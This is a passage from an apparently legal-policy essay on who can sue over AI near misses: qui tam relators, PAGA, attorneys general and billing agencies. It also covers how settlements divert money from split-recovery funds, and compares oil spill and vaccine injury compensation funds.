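For a near miss, the proportion would be far smaller, since almost everyone at risk escapes unharmed. None of them could claim damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. While the dangerous system was still in use, some might be able to seek a penalty payable to the fund, because under *Laidlaw*, deterrence counts as redress for people under a continuing threat. But they would have to show that the danger was imminent, which would be difficult with a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe. Spending money on precautions would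 not give them standing either, because in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to let people create standing by paying to avoid surveillance that they only feared.

State courts can hear claims that federal courts would dismiss because the plaintiff was not injured. In 2021, for example, North Carolina's highest court let a political candidate sue over an advertisement that lacked a required disclosure, without requiring him to show that it had harmed him. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in his *TransUnion* dissent that the federal limits do not bind state courts, even when they decide questions of federal law. He thought the ruling might therefore send such class actions to state courts, with no way for defendants to move them to federal court. States' rules differ, so a state legislature that wants people without injuries to enforce its law should at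 least make sure that they can sue in its own courts.

### Paying a private person to sue for the government

In a qui tam suit, a private person sues on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery. Thomas noted that the first US Congress passed statutes letting informers sue over harm to the public and split the penalties with the government. The main modern example is the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly submit false claims for federal money.

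The private plaintiff, called a relator, may have lost nothing to the fraud. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), a former employee accused a state agency of overcharging the federal government. The Supreme Court held that his hope of a bounty did not give him standing, any more than a bet on the outcome would have. He had standing because the government had suffered an injury, and the statute in effect assigned part of the government's claim to him. (He lost anyway, because the Court decided that the act does not let relators sue states.)

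This reasoning offers a way around *TransUnion* for near misses. The Court mentioned two injuries to the government, the money it lost and the violation of its laws. A near miss may cost the government nothing, but a developer that skipped a required safety test would have broken the law. In *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a relator could sue over a violation of law alone. Brooks Brothers had allegedly marked bow ties with the numbers of expired patents, which a statute prohibited. The case predates *TransUnion*, and another court might not follow it. Even so, a statute that assigns relators part of a penalty owed to the government would be more likely to survive a standing challenge than one that lets everyone on Earth claim damages for a risk.

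Relators' main advantage is that they often know things officials do not. Clarissa Zafirov, whose case is discussed below, was a doctor who accused medical companies of exaggerating patients' illnesses to increase payments from Medicare, the federal health program for older people. An employee of an AI developer might know that a system had failed a safety test, or that the company had never run one. A bounty would reward the employee for disclosing this information, which the company had a financial reason to hide.

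The government keeps a good deal of control over the case. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*, Willett (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the procedure. The relator files the complaint under seal and serves it only on the government, which has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over. If it declines, the relator may continue alone. The government can still join later for good cause, and can then ask the court to dismiss the case over the relator's objection.

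Brook Jackson, who had worked for a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, sued, claiming that the trials were scientifically unsound. The government first declined to join her suit, then later had it dismissed, arguing that her claims had no merit, conflicted with federal health policy and would require burdensome litigation. The court upheld the dismissal. The power to dismiss such suits allows officials to end a misguided one, but they could also use it to protect a company whose product the administration favors. A law on AI near misses could require the government to publish its reasons for a dismissal.

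A bounty also saves the government money, since relators and their lawyers can finance cases that officials decline. One such case, against the drug company Janssen, ended in a $1.64 billion verdict, according to Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate*. Relators can receive up to 30 percent of the recovery, which would be $600 million on a $2 billion near-miss penalty. That is probably far more than anyone needs to bring the case, so a statute could reduce the percentage as the recovery grows.

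The danger of too many suits is greatest when a bounty rewards people for finding technical violations. The patent-marking statute behind *Stauffer* allowed a fine of up to $500 per offense, half of it for whoever sued. After an appeals court ruled in 2009 that each mismarked article was a separate offense, people filed hundreds of suits over expired patent numbers on ordinary products. The ruling also raised the maximum possible fine in a suit filed in 2007, over more than 21 billion disposable cup lids, to more than $10 trillion. In 2011 Congress ended the bounty, allowing only the federal government to sue for the fine and limiting private suits to competitors who could show an injury. An AI statute that counted each copy or each use of a model as a violation would risk the same problem.

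Under the False Claims Act, only the first relator to file may bring a case based on a given set of facts. A similar rule for near misses would stop dozens of employees from suing over one incident, but it might reward someone for filing a thin complaint quickly.

### The constitutional challenge to qui tam suits

The relator's standing is settled, but her authority to act for the federal government is still disputed. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Tick Tock* describes three arguments against it, all based on Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president. Challengers argue that relators are in effect federal officers whom nobody appointed. They also argue that private people cannot hold the power to pursue penalties in the government's name. Their third argument is that the president cannot perform his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed without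 more control over these suits. Thomas, Kavanaugh and Justice Amy Coney Barrett have raised doubts about qui tam suits since 2023.

In 2024 a federal judge in Florida accepted the argument about appointments and dismissed Zafirov's suit. On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit unanimously reversed that decision in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026). According to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Holds That Qui Tam Provisions Of The False Claims Act*, the court reasoned that an officer must hold a continuing position, while a relator serves for only one case, is paid once if it succeeds, and has a personal role that nobody else can simply take over.

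The Eleventh Circuit upheld the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions under the Appointments Clause, as has every other appeals court to consider the question, according to *What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered* (Chenery, 2026). But the Eleventh Circuit sent the other two arguments back to the trial judge without deciding them. The law firm Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reported in September 2026 that other challenges were pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits. At the Third Circuit's hearing in the Janssen case, one judge asked why the challengers had attacked the whole system rather than only the suits that relators pursue alone. A ruling limited to those suits would still hurt a fund, because those are the suits the government has chosen not to pursue.

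Congress could reduce the risk by requiring an official to approve each suit, but private claimants would then be a weaker check on officials who fail to act. State legislatures have more freedom because Article II applies only to the federal government.

### California's version

California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) lets an employee sue an employer for labor-law penalties on the state's behalf. The employee must first notify the state's labor agency and wait to see whether it will act. The agency receives 65 percent of the penalties and the affected employees receive 35 percent. For cases begun before June 19, 2024, the split is 75 to 25.

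Suppose an employer owes $1 million for violations that affected 200 workers. Before the reform, the state received $750,000 and the workers $250,000, or $1,250 each if they shared it equally. Now the state receives $650,000 and each worker $1,750. The worker who brings the suit gets little more than her coworkers, so the extra $500 probably has a limited effect on the number of suits. Lawyers have a much stronger incentive to sue, because a losing employer also pays the plaintiff's legal fees.

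Business groups complained that lawyers used the law to extract settlements over minor errors, and they qualified a November 2024 ballot measure to replace it. They withdrew the measure when the legislature agreed to a compromise. Besides changing the split, the reform generally requires the plaintiff to have personally suffered each type of violation she sues over. It also caps penalties at 15 percent of the usual amount for an employer that took all reasonable steps to comply before receiving notice, and at 30 percent for one that did so within 60 days after receiving it.

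A lower penalty for careful employers gives them a reason to check their own compliance before anyone complains. The cap for those who act only after receiving notice is harder to justify for catastrophic risk, because an AI developer could run a dangerous system until someone noticed, fix it within 60 days and pay less than a third of the penalty.

Standing to bring a PAGA suit differs between state and federal court. In *Kim v. Reins International* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that an employee could continue a PAGA suit after settling his own claims. In *Magadia v. Wal-Mart* (2021), a federal appeals court held that a worker could not pursue PAGA penalties for missed meal breaks because he had not missed any himself. The court declined to treat him like a relator under the False Claims Act, partly because PAGA also gives money to employees who are not in the case and leaves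 the state too little control once a suit begins. A drafter who wants a bounty to work in federal court should therefore make clear that the claim belongs to the government and let officials step in at any stage.

### Attorneys general

An attorney general does not need a bounty as an incentive to sue. The federal government can also sue over violations that have completely stopped, as the Supreme Court noted when it distinguished *Steel Co.* from *Laidlaw*. The Justice Department could therefore seek a penalty, payable to a fund, for a near miss after the developer had withdrawn the system. A state attorney general can do the same under state law. The company usually cannot move such a case to federal court merely because it is based elsewhere, since a state is not a citizen of any state. New Mexico won its $375 million verdict against Meta in a suit of this kind.

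The main argument for this approach is public control. Kavanaugh wrote in *TransUnion* that the executive branch should decide how aggressively to enforce the law, since private plaintiffs are not accountable to the people. Most state attorneys general are elected, so voters can replace one who sues too often or too rarely. But an elected official may prefer a popular case to an important one, and may hesitate to sue a large employer in the state. After a near miss, there are also few victims to complain if the official does not sue.

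The *Laidlaw* case shows how weak public enforcement can be. When the environmental groups gave notice that they would sue, the company asked the state's environmental agency to sue it first. Laidlaw's lawyers drafted the complaint and the settlement, and the company paid the filing fee. On the last day of the notice period, Laidlaw agreed to pay the state $100,000. The trial judge later found that it had saved about $1.1 million by breaking its permit. The federal statute blocks a private suit if the government is already "diligently prosecuting" the violation, and Laidlaw argued that the state's case met this test. The judge disagreed, mainly because the state had not calculated how much the company had saved.

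A statute could make this protection more definite by letting a government case displace a private one only if the government seeks at least what the defendant gained from the violation. Even with the private suit against Laidlaw, penalties totaled $505,800, including the state's $100,000. That was less than half the company's gain, although the judge also took into account the legal fees it would have to pay.

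Expertise and money are further problems. Few attorneys general employ people who could prove the probability of an AI catastrophe. They can hire outside lawyers for a percentage of the recovery, as many states did when they sued tobacco companies in the 1990s. Forty-six states joined the 1998 settlement, which was worth more than $200 billion over its first 25 years. But those cases concerned illnesses that had already cost the states money. Private lawyers may be less willing to finance a near-miss case, in which they have to prove to a jury how likely a catastrophe was.

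Several states could also sue over the same incident. If 20 states each demanded the whole expected harm of $2 billion, the developer would face $40 billion in claims for one risk. A state law could credit the developer for payments to other states or limit the claim to expected harm within the state, which *State Farm* may require anyway.

### An agency that sends a bill

A legislature can also let an agency collect the money without a plaintiff. The agency decides that a company owes money and sends it a demand, much as a tax office does. The company must go to court if it wants to dispute the amount. Nobody needs standing to make the demand, and the agency can require companies to supply the information it uses.

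Federal agencies have less freedom to impose civil penalties without a jury trial than they once did. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud. The Court relied on the penalty's similarity to an old type of damages claim. A federal penalty for negligently deploying an AI system might be similar enough to require a jury too. The Seventh Amendment, on which *Jarkesy* rests, does not apply to state proceedings, though state constitutions have their own jury guarantees.

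The most ambitious recent laws of this type are the climate superfund laws that Vermont and New York passed in 2024. They charge large fossil fuel companies for some of the cost of adapting to climate change. They are modeled on the federal Superfund law of 1980, which makes companies pay to clean up hazardous waste. Both states apply strict liability to companies whose coal, oil and gas caused more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions over a set period, which runs from 1995 through 2024 in Vermont and begins in 2000 in New York.

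Each state calculates a company's share from the fuel it extracted or refined, using standard factors to convert coal, oil and gas into tons of emissions. They set the total in different ways:

- In Vermont, the state treasurer estimates what the emissions have cost the state and its residents, and the company pays in proportion to its share of emissions. If the treasurer found $5 billion of costs and a company's share was 2 percent, it would owe $100 million.
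- In New York, the legislature fixed the total at $75 billion over 25 years and divided it among all the companies above the threshold. A company with 4 percent of their combined emissions would owe $3 billion.

The money goes to state funds for climate adaptation projects such as flood protection, better drainage and stronger roads. Residents who have lost homes in floods do not receive awards, and the laws do not require them to take part in a lawsuit.

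New York's method is simpler and gives companies less to dispute, because no official has to estimate the cost. But it weakens the connection between the charge and the harm. If several companies successfully argued that the law did not apply to them, the others would owe more even though their emissions had not changed. Vermont's estimate keeps the connection but costs more to produce. Governor Phil Scott, who let the bill become law without signing it, warned that the legislature had provided only $600,000 for an analysis that would have to withstand attack from a well-funded industry.

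Neither law can do much to deter, because a company cannot reduce its bill for past emissions by changing what it does now. The laws might make companies expect similar charges in the future, but a charge fixed in advance would do so more directly. An AI statute modeled on them would also face Weil's objection to taxing AI risk, which is that there is no unit to charge for. Such a statute might work reasonably well for dividing the cost of a past disaster among several developers, if each one's contribution could be measured.

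The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute sued Vermont over its law in December 2024. West Virginia and 21 other states sued New York over its law in February 2025, and the federal government sued both states that May. The challengers argue that federal law alone governs emissions that cross state borders, that a state cannot charge companies for conduct around the world, and that it is unfair to impose liability for fuel that was legal to sell. The states reply that they are recovering costs within their borders and do not regulate how much anyone emits. At the end of 2025, the cases were still before federal trial judges, none of whom had ruled on whether the laws were valid. Neither state had billed a company.

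Vermont and New York face an unfavorable precedent. In *City of New York v. Chevron* (2021), the federal appeals court that covers both states dismissed the city's suit against five oil companies for the cost of adapting to climate change. It held that making them pay for worldwide emissions would in effect regulate those emissions. The states can point out that they acted through legislation, but the charge still depends on fuel burned elsewhere. A state that billed an AI developer for endangering the whole world could expect a similar objection.

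An agency has the best chance of developing expertise, because it deals with the same companies every year and can keep specialists on staff. It also has less reason to make duplicate claims, since it can send each company a single bill. But elected officials can cut its budget or tell it to stop. Paying the agency from the money it collects would protect it from budget cuts but give it a reason to overcharge. A fee on all developers, set by the legislature and independent of the size of any penalty, would give the agency a steadier budget without that incentive.

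### Letting one claimant act when another does not

A near-miss law can allow more than one claimant. An agency could assess the penalty first, since it would have the test results and the staff to interpret them. If it found a violation and the developer refused to pay, the attorney general could sue. A private person could also file a sealed complaint, as a relator does under the False Claims Act, and proceed alone if officials had not acted by a fixed deadline. An employee who knew of a concealed test failure could then force officials at least to consider the evidence. Injured people would keep their own claims for compensation.

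The order in which claimants may sue matters because each can cause problems for the others. If relators could sue before the agency had investigated, the developer might face a trial while engineers were still working out what had gone wrong. If any government action blocked relators' suits, the developer could arrange to pay the government a small penalty, as Laidlaw did. The statute could avoid both problems by giving the agency a deadline, perhaps six months, and then letting a relator proceed unless the agency had demanded at least the minimum penalty set by law.

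## Keeping settlements from bypassing the fund

Most civil cases end in a settlement, in which the defendant pays the plaintiff to drop the case. Under split-recovery statutes, the fund typically receives a share of the punitive damages that a court awards but nothing from a settlement before trial. The parties can therefore keep the fund's share for themselves by settling, and the defendant may pay much less than it would if there were no fund.

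### How the fund's share lowers the settlement

Suppose a plaintiff has a 50 percent chance of winning $100 million in punitive damages, of which she would keep 25 percent. A trial would cost each side $2 million. She can expect to gain $12.5 million from a trial, or $10.5 million after her costs, so she will accept any settlement above $10.5 million. The defendant can expect to lose $50 million plus its costs, so it will pay up to $52 million. If they split the difference, they settle for $31.25 million.

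Without the fund, the plaintiff would hold out for at least $48 million, and an even split would put the settlement at $50 million. The statute has cut the defendant's payment by 37.5 percent, which weakens deterrence. Only the defendant gains, because the fund gets nothing and the plaintiff gets less than before.

The gap between what the defendant would pay and what the plaintiff would accept has grown from $4 million to $41.5 million. The extra $37.5 million is exactly what the fund could have expected from a trial. How much of it the defendant saves depends on who has more bargaining power:

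| Who sets the amount | Settlement with no fund | Settlement if a fund takes 75% at trial |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff | $52 million | $52 million |
| Both equally | $50 million | $31.25 million |
| The defendant | $48 million | $10.5 million |

Polinsky and Che assume that the plaintiff makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. She asks for the most the defendant would pay, so settling costs it as much as a trial and deterrence is not weakened. They therefore favor settlements because they are cheaper than trials. But they concede that if the defendant made the only offer, it would pay less and take less care, and the law might need to discourage settlements. The fund receives nothing from a settlement, even when the plaintiff has all the bargaining power.

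The opposite problem arises when the state adds to the plaintiff's award. Suppose she would receive $3 million at trial, $1 million from the defendant and $2 million from the state, and each side would save $100,000 by settling. She will not take less than $2.9 million, and the defendant will not pay more than $1.1 million, so they go to trial. Polinsky and Che suggest that if a court can observe the settlement, it could have the state add to it. The state would have to add $1.8 million, which is less than the $2 million it would pay after a trial.

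A legislature could try to restore deterrence by raising punitive damages. In the first example, the award would have to rise from $100 million to $160 million to bring an even settlement back to $50 million. A defendant that went to trial would then expect to lose $82 million. The award might have to rise further, because a defendant facing a larger award would defend itself harder, and the plaintiff would then settle for less. For this reason, Choi and Sanchirico find that the possibility of settlement weakens the deterrent effect of raising the defendant's payment, relative to raising the plaintiff's award.

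### When the defendant knows more than the plaintiff

Some cases go to trial even though both sides could gain by settling. *Found Money?* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2000) explains this by assuming that the defendant knows how likely it is to owe punitive damages but the plaintiff does not. In the model, the plaintiff's lawyer pays for the trial and takes a percentage of whatever the plaintiff receives.

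In one version of their model, the defendant makes the only offer. Leaving out compensatory damages, let *P* be the punitive award, *θ* the chance that the court will grant it, *f* the plaintiff's share and *c* the defendant's trial costs. The defendant offers *fθP*, which is what the plaintiff would expect from a trial if she knew *θ*. She must sometimes reject low offers, because otherwise every defendant would claim that the case against it was weak. The probability that she rejects the offer and goes to trial is

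*1 − [((1 − f)θP + c) / ((1 − f)P + c)]^(f/(1 − f))*

In the other version, the plaintiff makes a single demand without knowing *θ*. If every value of *θ* is equally likely, a defendant goes to trial when its *θ* is below *(P − c)/((2 − f)P)* and otherwise pays the demand. The table applies both versions to a $100 million award and trial costs of $2 million, with a 50 percent chance of punitive damages in the version where the defendant makes the offer.

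| Plaintiff's share | Defendant's offer | Chance of trial | Plaintiff's demand | Chance of trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 million | Nearly 100% | $100 million | 98% |
| 50% | $25 million | 48% | $67 million | 65% |
| 25% | $12.5 million | 20% | $58 million | 56% |
| 0% | Nothing | 0% | $51 million | 49% |

These trial rates are unrealistically high, partly because the model allows only one offer and the trial is cheap for a case of this size. But in both versions, a larger share for the fund leads to more frequent and smaller settlements. When the defendant makes the offer, cutting the plaintiff's share from 100 to 25 percent reduces the defendant's expected loss from about $52 million to about $20 million.

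A larger share can therefore bring the fund less money. When the defendant makes the offer, a fund entitled to all the punitive damages receives nothing, because every case settles. Daughety and Reinganum calculate that if each side is equally likely to make the offer, the fund raises the most money when the plaintiff's share is between 45 and 55 percent. In Iowa, where the plaintiff's legal fees come out of the state's share, the fund raises the most when the plaintiff's share is between 30 and 37 percent. These figures come from computer calculations that assume every value of *θ* is equally likely. Shares in these ranges maximize the fund's revenue, but deterrence falls whenever the plaintiff keeps less.

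Daughety and Reinganum also question the belief that these statutes discourage lawsuits. A lawyer may refuse a weak case because the client would insist on an expensive trial. If the client would keep only half the punitive damages, she is more willing to settle, which saves the lawyer the cost of a trial. Under their assumptions, including a one-third fee, the statutes encourage lawyers to bring some weak cases they would otherwise turn down.

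### Experiments with students

Nikitin, Babcock and Landeo (2004), in *Split-Award Tort Reform and Settlement Outcomes*, tested a similar model on 70 undergraduates at the University of Alberta, in eight sessions. A student playing the firm chose how much to spend on preventing accidents, then bargained with a student playing the injured party. The researchers compared a rule that gave the state half of the award with one that gave it nothing. When the state took half, settlements were significantly more common, and defendants' litigation expenses and plaintiffs' net compensation were significantly lower.

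*Tort Reform, Disputes and Belief Formation* (Landeo 2009) used a more realistic case with 106 students. Each pair read the same 14-page file about a $1 million claim for punitive damages and bargained anonymously by computer for up to four five-minute rounds. Each failed round cost both sides $10,000 in the game's money. If they never agreed, the plaintiff kept either all of the court's award or only 25 percent. Settlements were significantly lower when the plaintiff would keep 25 percent, and the rule also affected what plaintiffs considered a fair settlement.

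The experiments support the prediction that the parties will bargain around the state's share, but they cannot show how large the effect would be in a catastrophic case. The students in the 2009 study earned an average of about 21 Canadian dollars from the game, and no lawyers negotiated for them. A company facing a $100 million claim may also care about publicity or about encouraging other plaintiffs.

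Overconfidence is another reason real cases fail to settle. In experiments described by Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, people who knew which side they were on before reading the case file disagreed more about the likely award and settled less often. A fund's share can make settlement easier despite such disagreements. Suppose the plaintiff in the $100 million case thinks she has a 60 percent chance of winning, while the defendant puts it at 40 percent. Without a fund, she wants at least $58 million and the defendant will pay at most $42 million, so they go to trial. If the fund would take 75 percent of any judgment, she will accept $13 million and the defendant will still pay up to $42 million, so they can easily agree.

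The effect on safety is harder to test. In their theoretical paper *Split-Award Tort Reform, Firm's Level of Care, and Litigation Outcomes*, Landeo and Nikitin find that reducing the plaintiff's share leads firms to take less care, which causes more accidents. The effect on the number of trials is ambiguous, partly because more accidents can produce more trials even if a smaller proportion of disputes reach court.

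### Settling after the verdict

The parties can still avoid the fund by settling after a jury awards punitive damages, because the defendant can threaten to appeal. Suppose the jury awards $100 million and there is a 20 percent chance that an appeals court will overturn the award. Leaving aside the cost of the appeal, the defendant can expect to pay $80 million, of which $20 million would go to the plaintiff and $60 million to the fund. If the plaintiff and defendant settle for $50 million instead, each is $30 million better off and the fund gets nothing.

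In 1992, an Iowa jury awarded two hotel guests $300,000 in compensatory damages and $4 million in punitive damages because their room had a two-way mirror covering a hole in the wall. The parties then settled for $1 million. Daughety and Reinganum report that $300,000 of this covered the compensatory damages and the other $700,000 counted as punitive. The guests received $175,000 of the punitive part, their lawyers about $233,000 and the state about $292,000. If the verdict had stood, the state would have received about $1.67 million.

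In *Patton v. Target*, a jury awarded punitive damages against the retailer, and the parties settled before the court entered judgment. Oregon objected that they could not bargain away its 60 percent share without its consent. The Oregon Supreme Court appears to have ruled against the state in 2010. If so, the parties could defeat the state's claim to a share by settling before judgment. The dispute was over how to read Oregon's statute, so a drafter should check the decision and any later amendments before relying on it.

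### Remedies and their costs

The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, found in a working group draft that some states considered their split-recovery statutes effective, while others considered theirs ineffective because of poor drafting or time limits. Drafters can deal with settlements in several ways.

**A levy on settlements.** If the fund took 75 percent of any settlement of a punitive claim, the plaintiff in the $100 million case would have to settle for at least $42 million to keep $10.5 million. The defendant would still pay up to $52 million. If they split the difference, they would settle for $47 million, with $35.25 million going to the fund and $11.75 million to the plaintiff. The levy would therefore restore most of the deterrence and give the fund money. The main drawback is that more cases would go to trial. The overconfident parties, for example, could no longer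 settle, because the plaintiff would need $52 million and the defendant would pay only $42 million.

**A ban on relabeling punitive damages as compensation.** A 75 percent levy on punitive damages saves the parties 75 cents for every dollar of a settlement they label compensatory instead of punitive. Adam Smith, Esq., a blog about the legal business, predicts that parties will settle after a verdict and describe the whole payment as compensation. A statute could treat any amount above the jury's compensatory award as punitive. Under this rule, $700,000 of the Iowa parties' $1 million settlement would have counted as punitive even if they had called all of it compensation.

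If a case settles before a verdict, there is no jury figure for the plaintiff's losses, so a judge would have to estimate them. That is easier after an AI near miss, where punitive damages might be 200 times the compensatory damages, because a $500 million settlement would clearly exceed compensation for $10 million of injuries. In an ordinary case, the judge could need much of the same evidence as a trial, and an estimate that is too low could take money from an injured person who needs it. *Uncle Sam and the Partitioning Punitive Problem*, an article that also warns about settlements after the verdict, instead proposes expanding the existing federal tax on punitive damages. But parties could also avoid a tax by relabeling damages.

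The state could require the parties to notify it before a proposed settlement takes effect. This would cost little and give officials time to object. In Iowa, the attorney general's staff advise the parties during negotiations after a trial, which may help explain why the state received something from the hotel settlement. But notice alone does not help if the state has no right to the money. The duty would also need to cover settlements reached before anyone files a lawsuit, or notice would come too late.

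**Court approval.** Polinsky and Che note that judges often have to approve settlements in class actions. A similar rule could let a judge reject a settlement that paid the fund too little. Approval takes time and may require the parties to disclose terms they want to keep confidential. Both parties would also want the settlement approved, so someone should represent the fund at the hearing.

The strongest protection is to let the state veto settlements, but the state could use this power at the plaintiff's expense. Suppose that after the $100 million verdict, the defendant offers $80 million, with $60 million going to the fund and $20 million to the plaintiff. If the state refuses, hoping to collect the full $75 million, the plaintiff faces a 20 percent chance of getting no punitive damages at all. The statute could require the state to guarantee the plaintiff her share of the offer, here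 $20 million, whenever it vetoes a settlement she wants to accept. A veto also gives the state more control over the lawsuit, which would strengthen a defendant's argument that the payment is a fine.

A less drastic rule would let the plaintiff settle her own share but not the fund's. She could leave the case when she wanted, and the state could continue it or negotiate separately. The defendant would then have to settle twice to end the dispute, so it would offer her less. Once she settled, she would also have no reason to help prove the case, so the statute should require her to hand over her evidence and testify if the fund's claim goes to trial.

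## Paying victims and choosing what else the fund pays for

Some of a compensation fund's payout rules matter mainly to claimants, but others determine whether the company that caused the harm ever bears the cost. For example, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays claims and then bills the spiller. But the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program pays from a flat tax, so a maker whose vaccine injures more people owes no more per dose than its competitors.

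### The terms of a claim

If the computer worm that escapes from an AI developer disables a million computers, their owners suffer losses, and so do shops whose suppliers cannot deliver and workers whom those shops send home. A fund that paid everyone could not predict what it would owe. A fund can limit the total by covering only certain kinds of loss, such as damaged property, or only losses above a minimum.

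A claimant to a no-fault fund does not have to prove that the developer was careless, but usually still has to show what caused the loss. The fund can make this easier with a presumption, which might be that the worm damaged any computer that ran the affected software and failed in the same week. Suppose 50,000 of the million computers would have failed anyway, the average loss is $1,000 and an investigation costs $200 per claim. With the presumption, the fund would pay $50 million for losses the worm did not cause but save $200 million on investigations.

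The fund can pay each claimant's actual loss or a fixed amount from a schedule. A schedule is quick and leaves little to argue about, but it underpays the people with the largest losses. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) note in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* that no-fault schemes typically pay only part of a loss because their money is limited, while a plaintiff who wins in court recovers all of it. A cap on the total paid for one incident protects the fund, but if claims exceed the cap, the fund must either cut every payment or pay the early claimants and turn the rest away.

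A claimant who accepts payment from the fund usually gives up the right to sue. If that right passes to the fund by subrogation, the developer still owes the money and the fund can collect it. If the right disappears, the fund's contributors pay instead of the developer, which weakens deterrence.

### Oil spills

Congress created the oil spill fund in 1986 and set the related liability rules in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* disaster. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) explains that a company responsible for a spill may have to pay for cleanup, damage to natural resources and specified economic losses, such as lost profits, under the act. The company's only defenses are acts of God, acts of war and the conduct of certain third parties, so claimants do not have to prove carelessness.

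A fisherman who loses a season's catch must normally ask the company for payment first. If the company refuses or does not settle within 90 days, he can sue it or apply to the fund, which the Coast Guard runs. When the fund pays him, it takes over his claim and can recover the money from the company.

The company therefore has nearly the same reason to prevent a spill as it would if everyone sued, provided it can pay and the fund pursues it. But the act limits what a spiller owes unless it was grossly negligent, engaged in willful misconduct or broke a federal safety rule. If a company pays more than its limit, it can ask the fund for the difference. Suppose the limit is $200 million and a spill costs $500 million. The company bears the first $200 million and the fund bears the other $300 million, so the company gains nothing from a precaution that would reduce the cost from $500 million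 to $200 million.

Most of the fund's money has come from a tax on oil, which began at 5 cents a barrel in 1990 and reached 9 cents in 2017. Like any flat levy, the tax did little to deter spills. An older Congressional Research Service estimate implies that the 9-cent rate raised about $500 million a year. Congress has repeatedly let the tax lapse, most recently on December 31, 2025, according to the IRS (2026). The 18 cents a barrel still charged on oil in 2026 goes to the separate Superfund for hazardous waste.

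The fund could operate without the tax for a while. Its balance rose from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024. It earned $362 million in interest that year, more than its recent annual spending. But it can pay at most $1.5 billion for any one incident, including at most $750 million for natural resources.

### Vaccine injuries

In the 1980s, families won lawsuits against the makers of a vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. All but one maker left the market and shortages followed, as CBS News' *Vaccine court* (2025) recounts. Congress responded in 1986 by partly shielding manufacturers from liability and creating a no-fault compensation program. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), an injured person files a petition against the secretary of health and human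 services rather than the manufacturer. Judicial officers called special masters decide the case.

An official table lists injuries for each vaccine. If a listed injury meets the table's conditions, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government must prove another cause to avoid paying. Anyone with an unlisted injury must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it or made it significantly worse.

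The program pays medical expenses, lost wages and reasonable legal fees. It does not cap the total award, but it limits compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000 and pays $250,000 for a death, according to a December 2025 overview from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the program. Congress set these amounts in 1986 and has not raised them, so inflation has removed roughly two-thirds of their value.

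HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) reports that people had filed 30,096 petitions by August 1, 2026. The program had compensated 13,310, dismissed 13,360, and paid out about $5.6 billion. Recent petitioners have been compensated more often than earlier ones. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counted 1,713 decisions between June 2024 and November 2025, about 85 percent of which led to compensation. Many were settlements, in which the government does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury.

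The average petition takes two to three years. In fiscal 2025, the program paid petitioners $142.9 million and their lawyers $63.8 million, or about 45 cents in legal fees for every dollar of compensation. That is less than half the cost Shavell cites for ordinary litigation, though the 45 cents excludes what the government spends on its own lawyers and the special masters. Lawyers can collect fees even when they lose, which makes it easier for people with uncertain cases to find a lawyer.

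Some petitioners wait a long time and receive no money. KFF Health News' *Teen never got his day in vaccine court* (2026) describes a Florida mother who filed in 2022 over her son's chronic arm and shoulder pain. Her lawyer later advised her to leave the program and sue the manufacturer. She refused, the lawyer withdrew, and the program eventually dismissed the case.

Petitioners can leave the program because the 1986 act delays the right to sue without abolishing it. They can reject its decision, or withdraw if there is none after 240 days, and then sue the manufacturer. But in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the act bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective. The remaining claims mainly concern manufacturing faults and inadequate warnings. The act also lets the fund take over the rights of people it has paid, but those rights are worth little when the manufacturer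 has a defense to the main claim.

The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. The tax is 75 cents on a flu shot and $2.25 on a combined shot for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The table applies these rates to HRSA's figures for doses distributed and petitions filed between 2006 and 2024.

| Vaccine | Tax per dose | Petitions paid per million doses | Approximate tax for each petition paid |
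|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | $0.75 | 3.1 | $250,000 |
| Tetanus, diphtheria and pertussis (Tdap) | $2.25 | 2.6 | $880,000 |
| Human papillomavirus (HPV) | $0.75 | 1.3 | $600,000 |
| MMR | $2.25 | 1.2 | $2 million |

Of the four vaccines, the flu vaccine has the most paid petitions per dose and one of the two lowest taxes. Petition counts are a rough guide to harm, because they leave out the dollars paid and a paid petition does not prove that the vaccine caused the injury. But the tax would not change even if the true injury rates were known exactly.

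A flat tax is easier to defend for vaccines than for most dangerous products. Regulators must approve a vaccine before anyone can sell it, and Congress's main worry was that manufacturers would stop making vaccines. Copying the tax and legal protection for an industry that has no similar approval process would remove much of the pressure on companies to be careful, without replacing it.

The burden of proof can matter more to claimants than any other rule. A separate federal program covers COVID-19 vaccines and other emergency products. Claimants generally have one year to file, and the program does not pay their lawyers. Officials decide claims without a court and require strong scientific evidence of causation. By June 1, 2026, they had decided 8,004 claims, found 149 eligible and paid 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Some of the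 denied claims were probably weaker than those in the older program, but claimants with real injuries also have a harder case to make than they would there.

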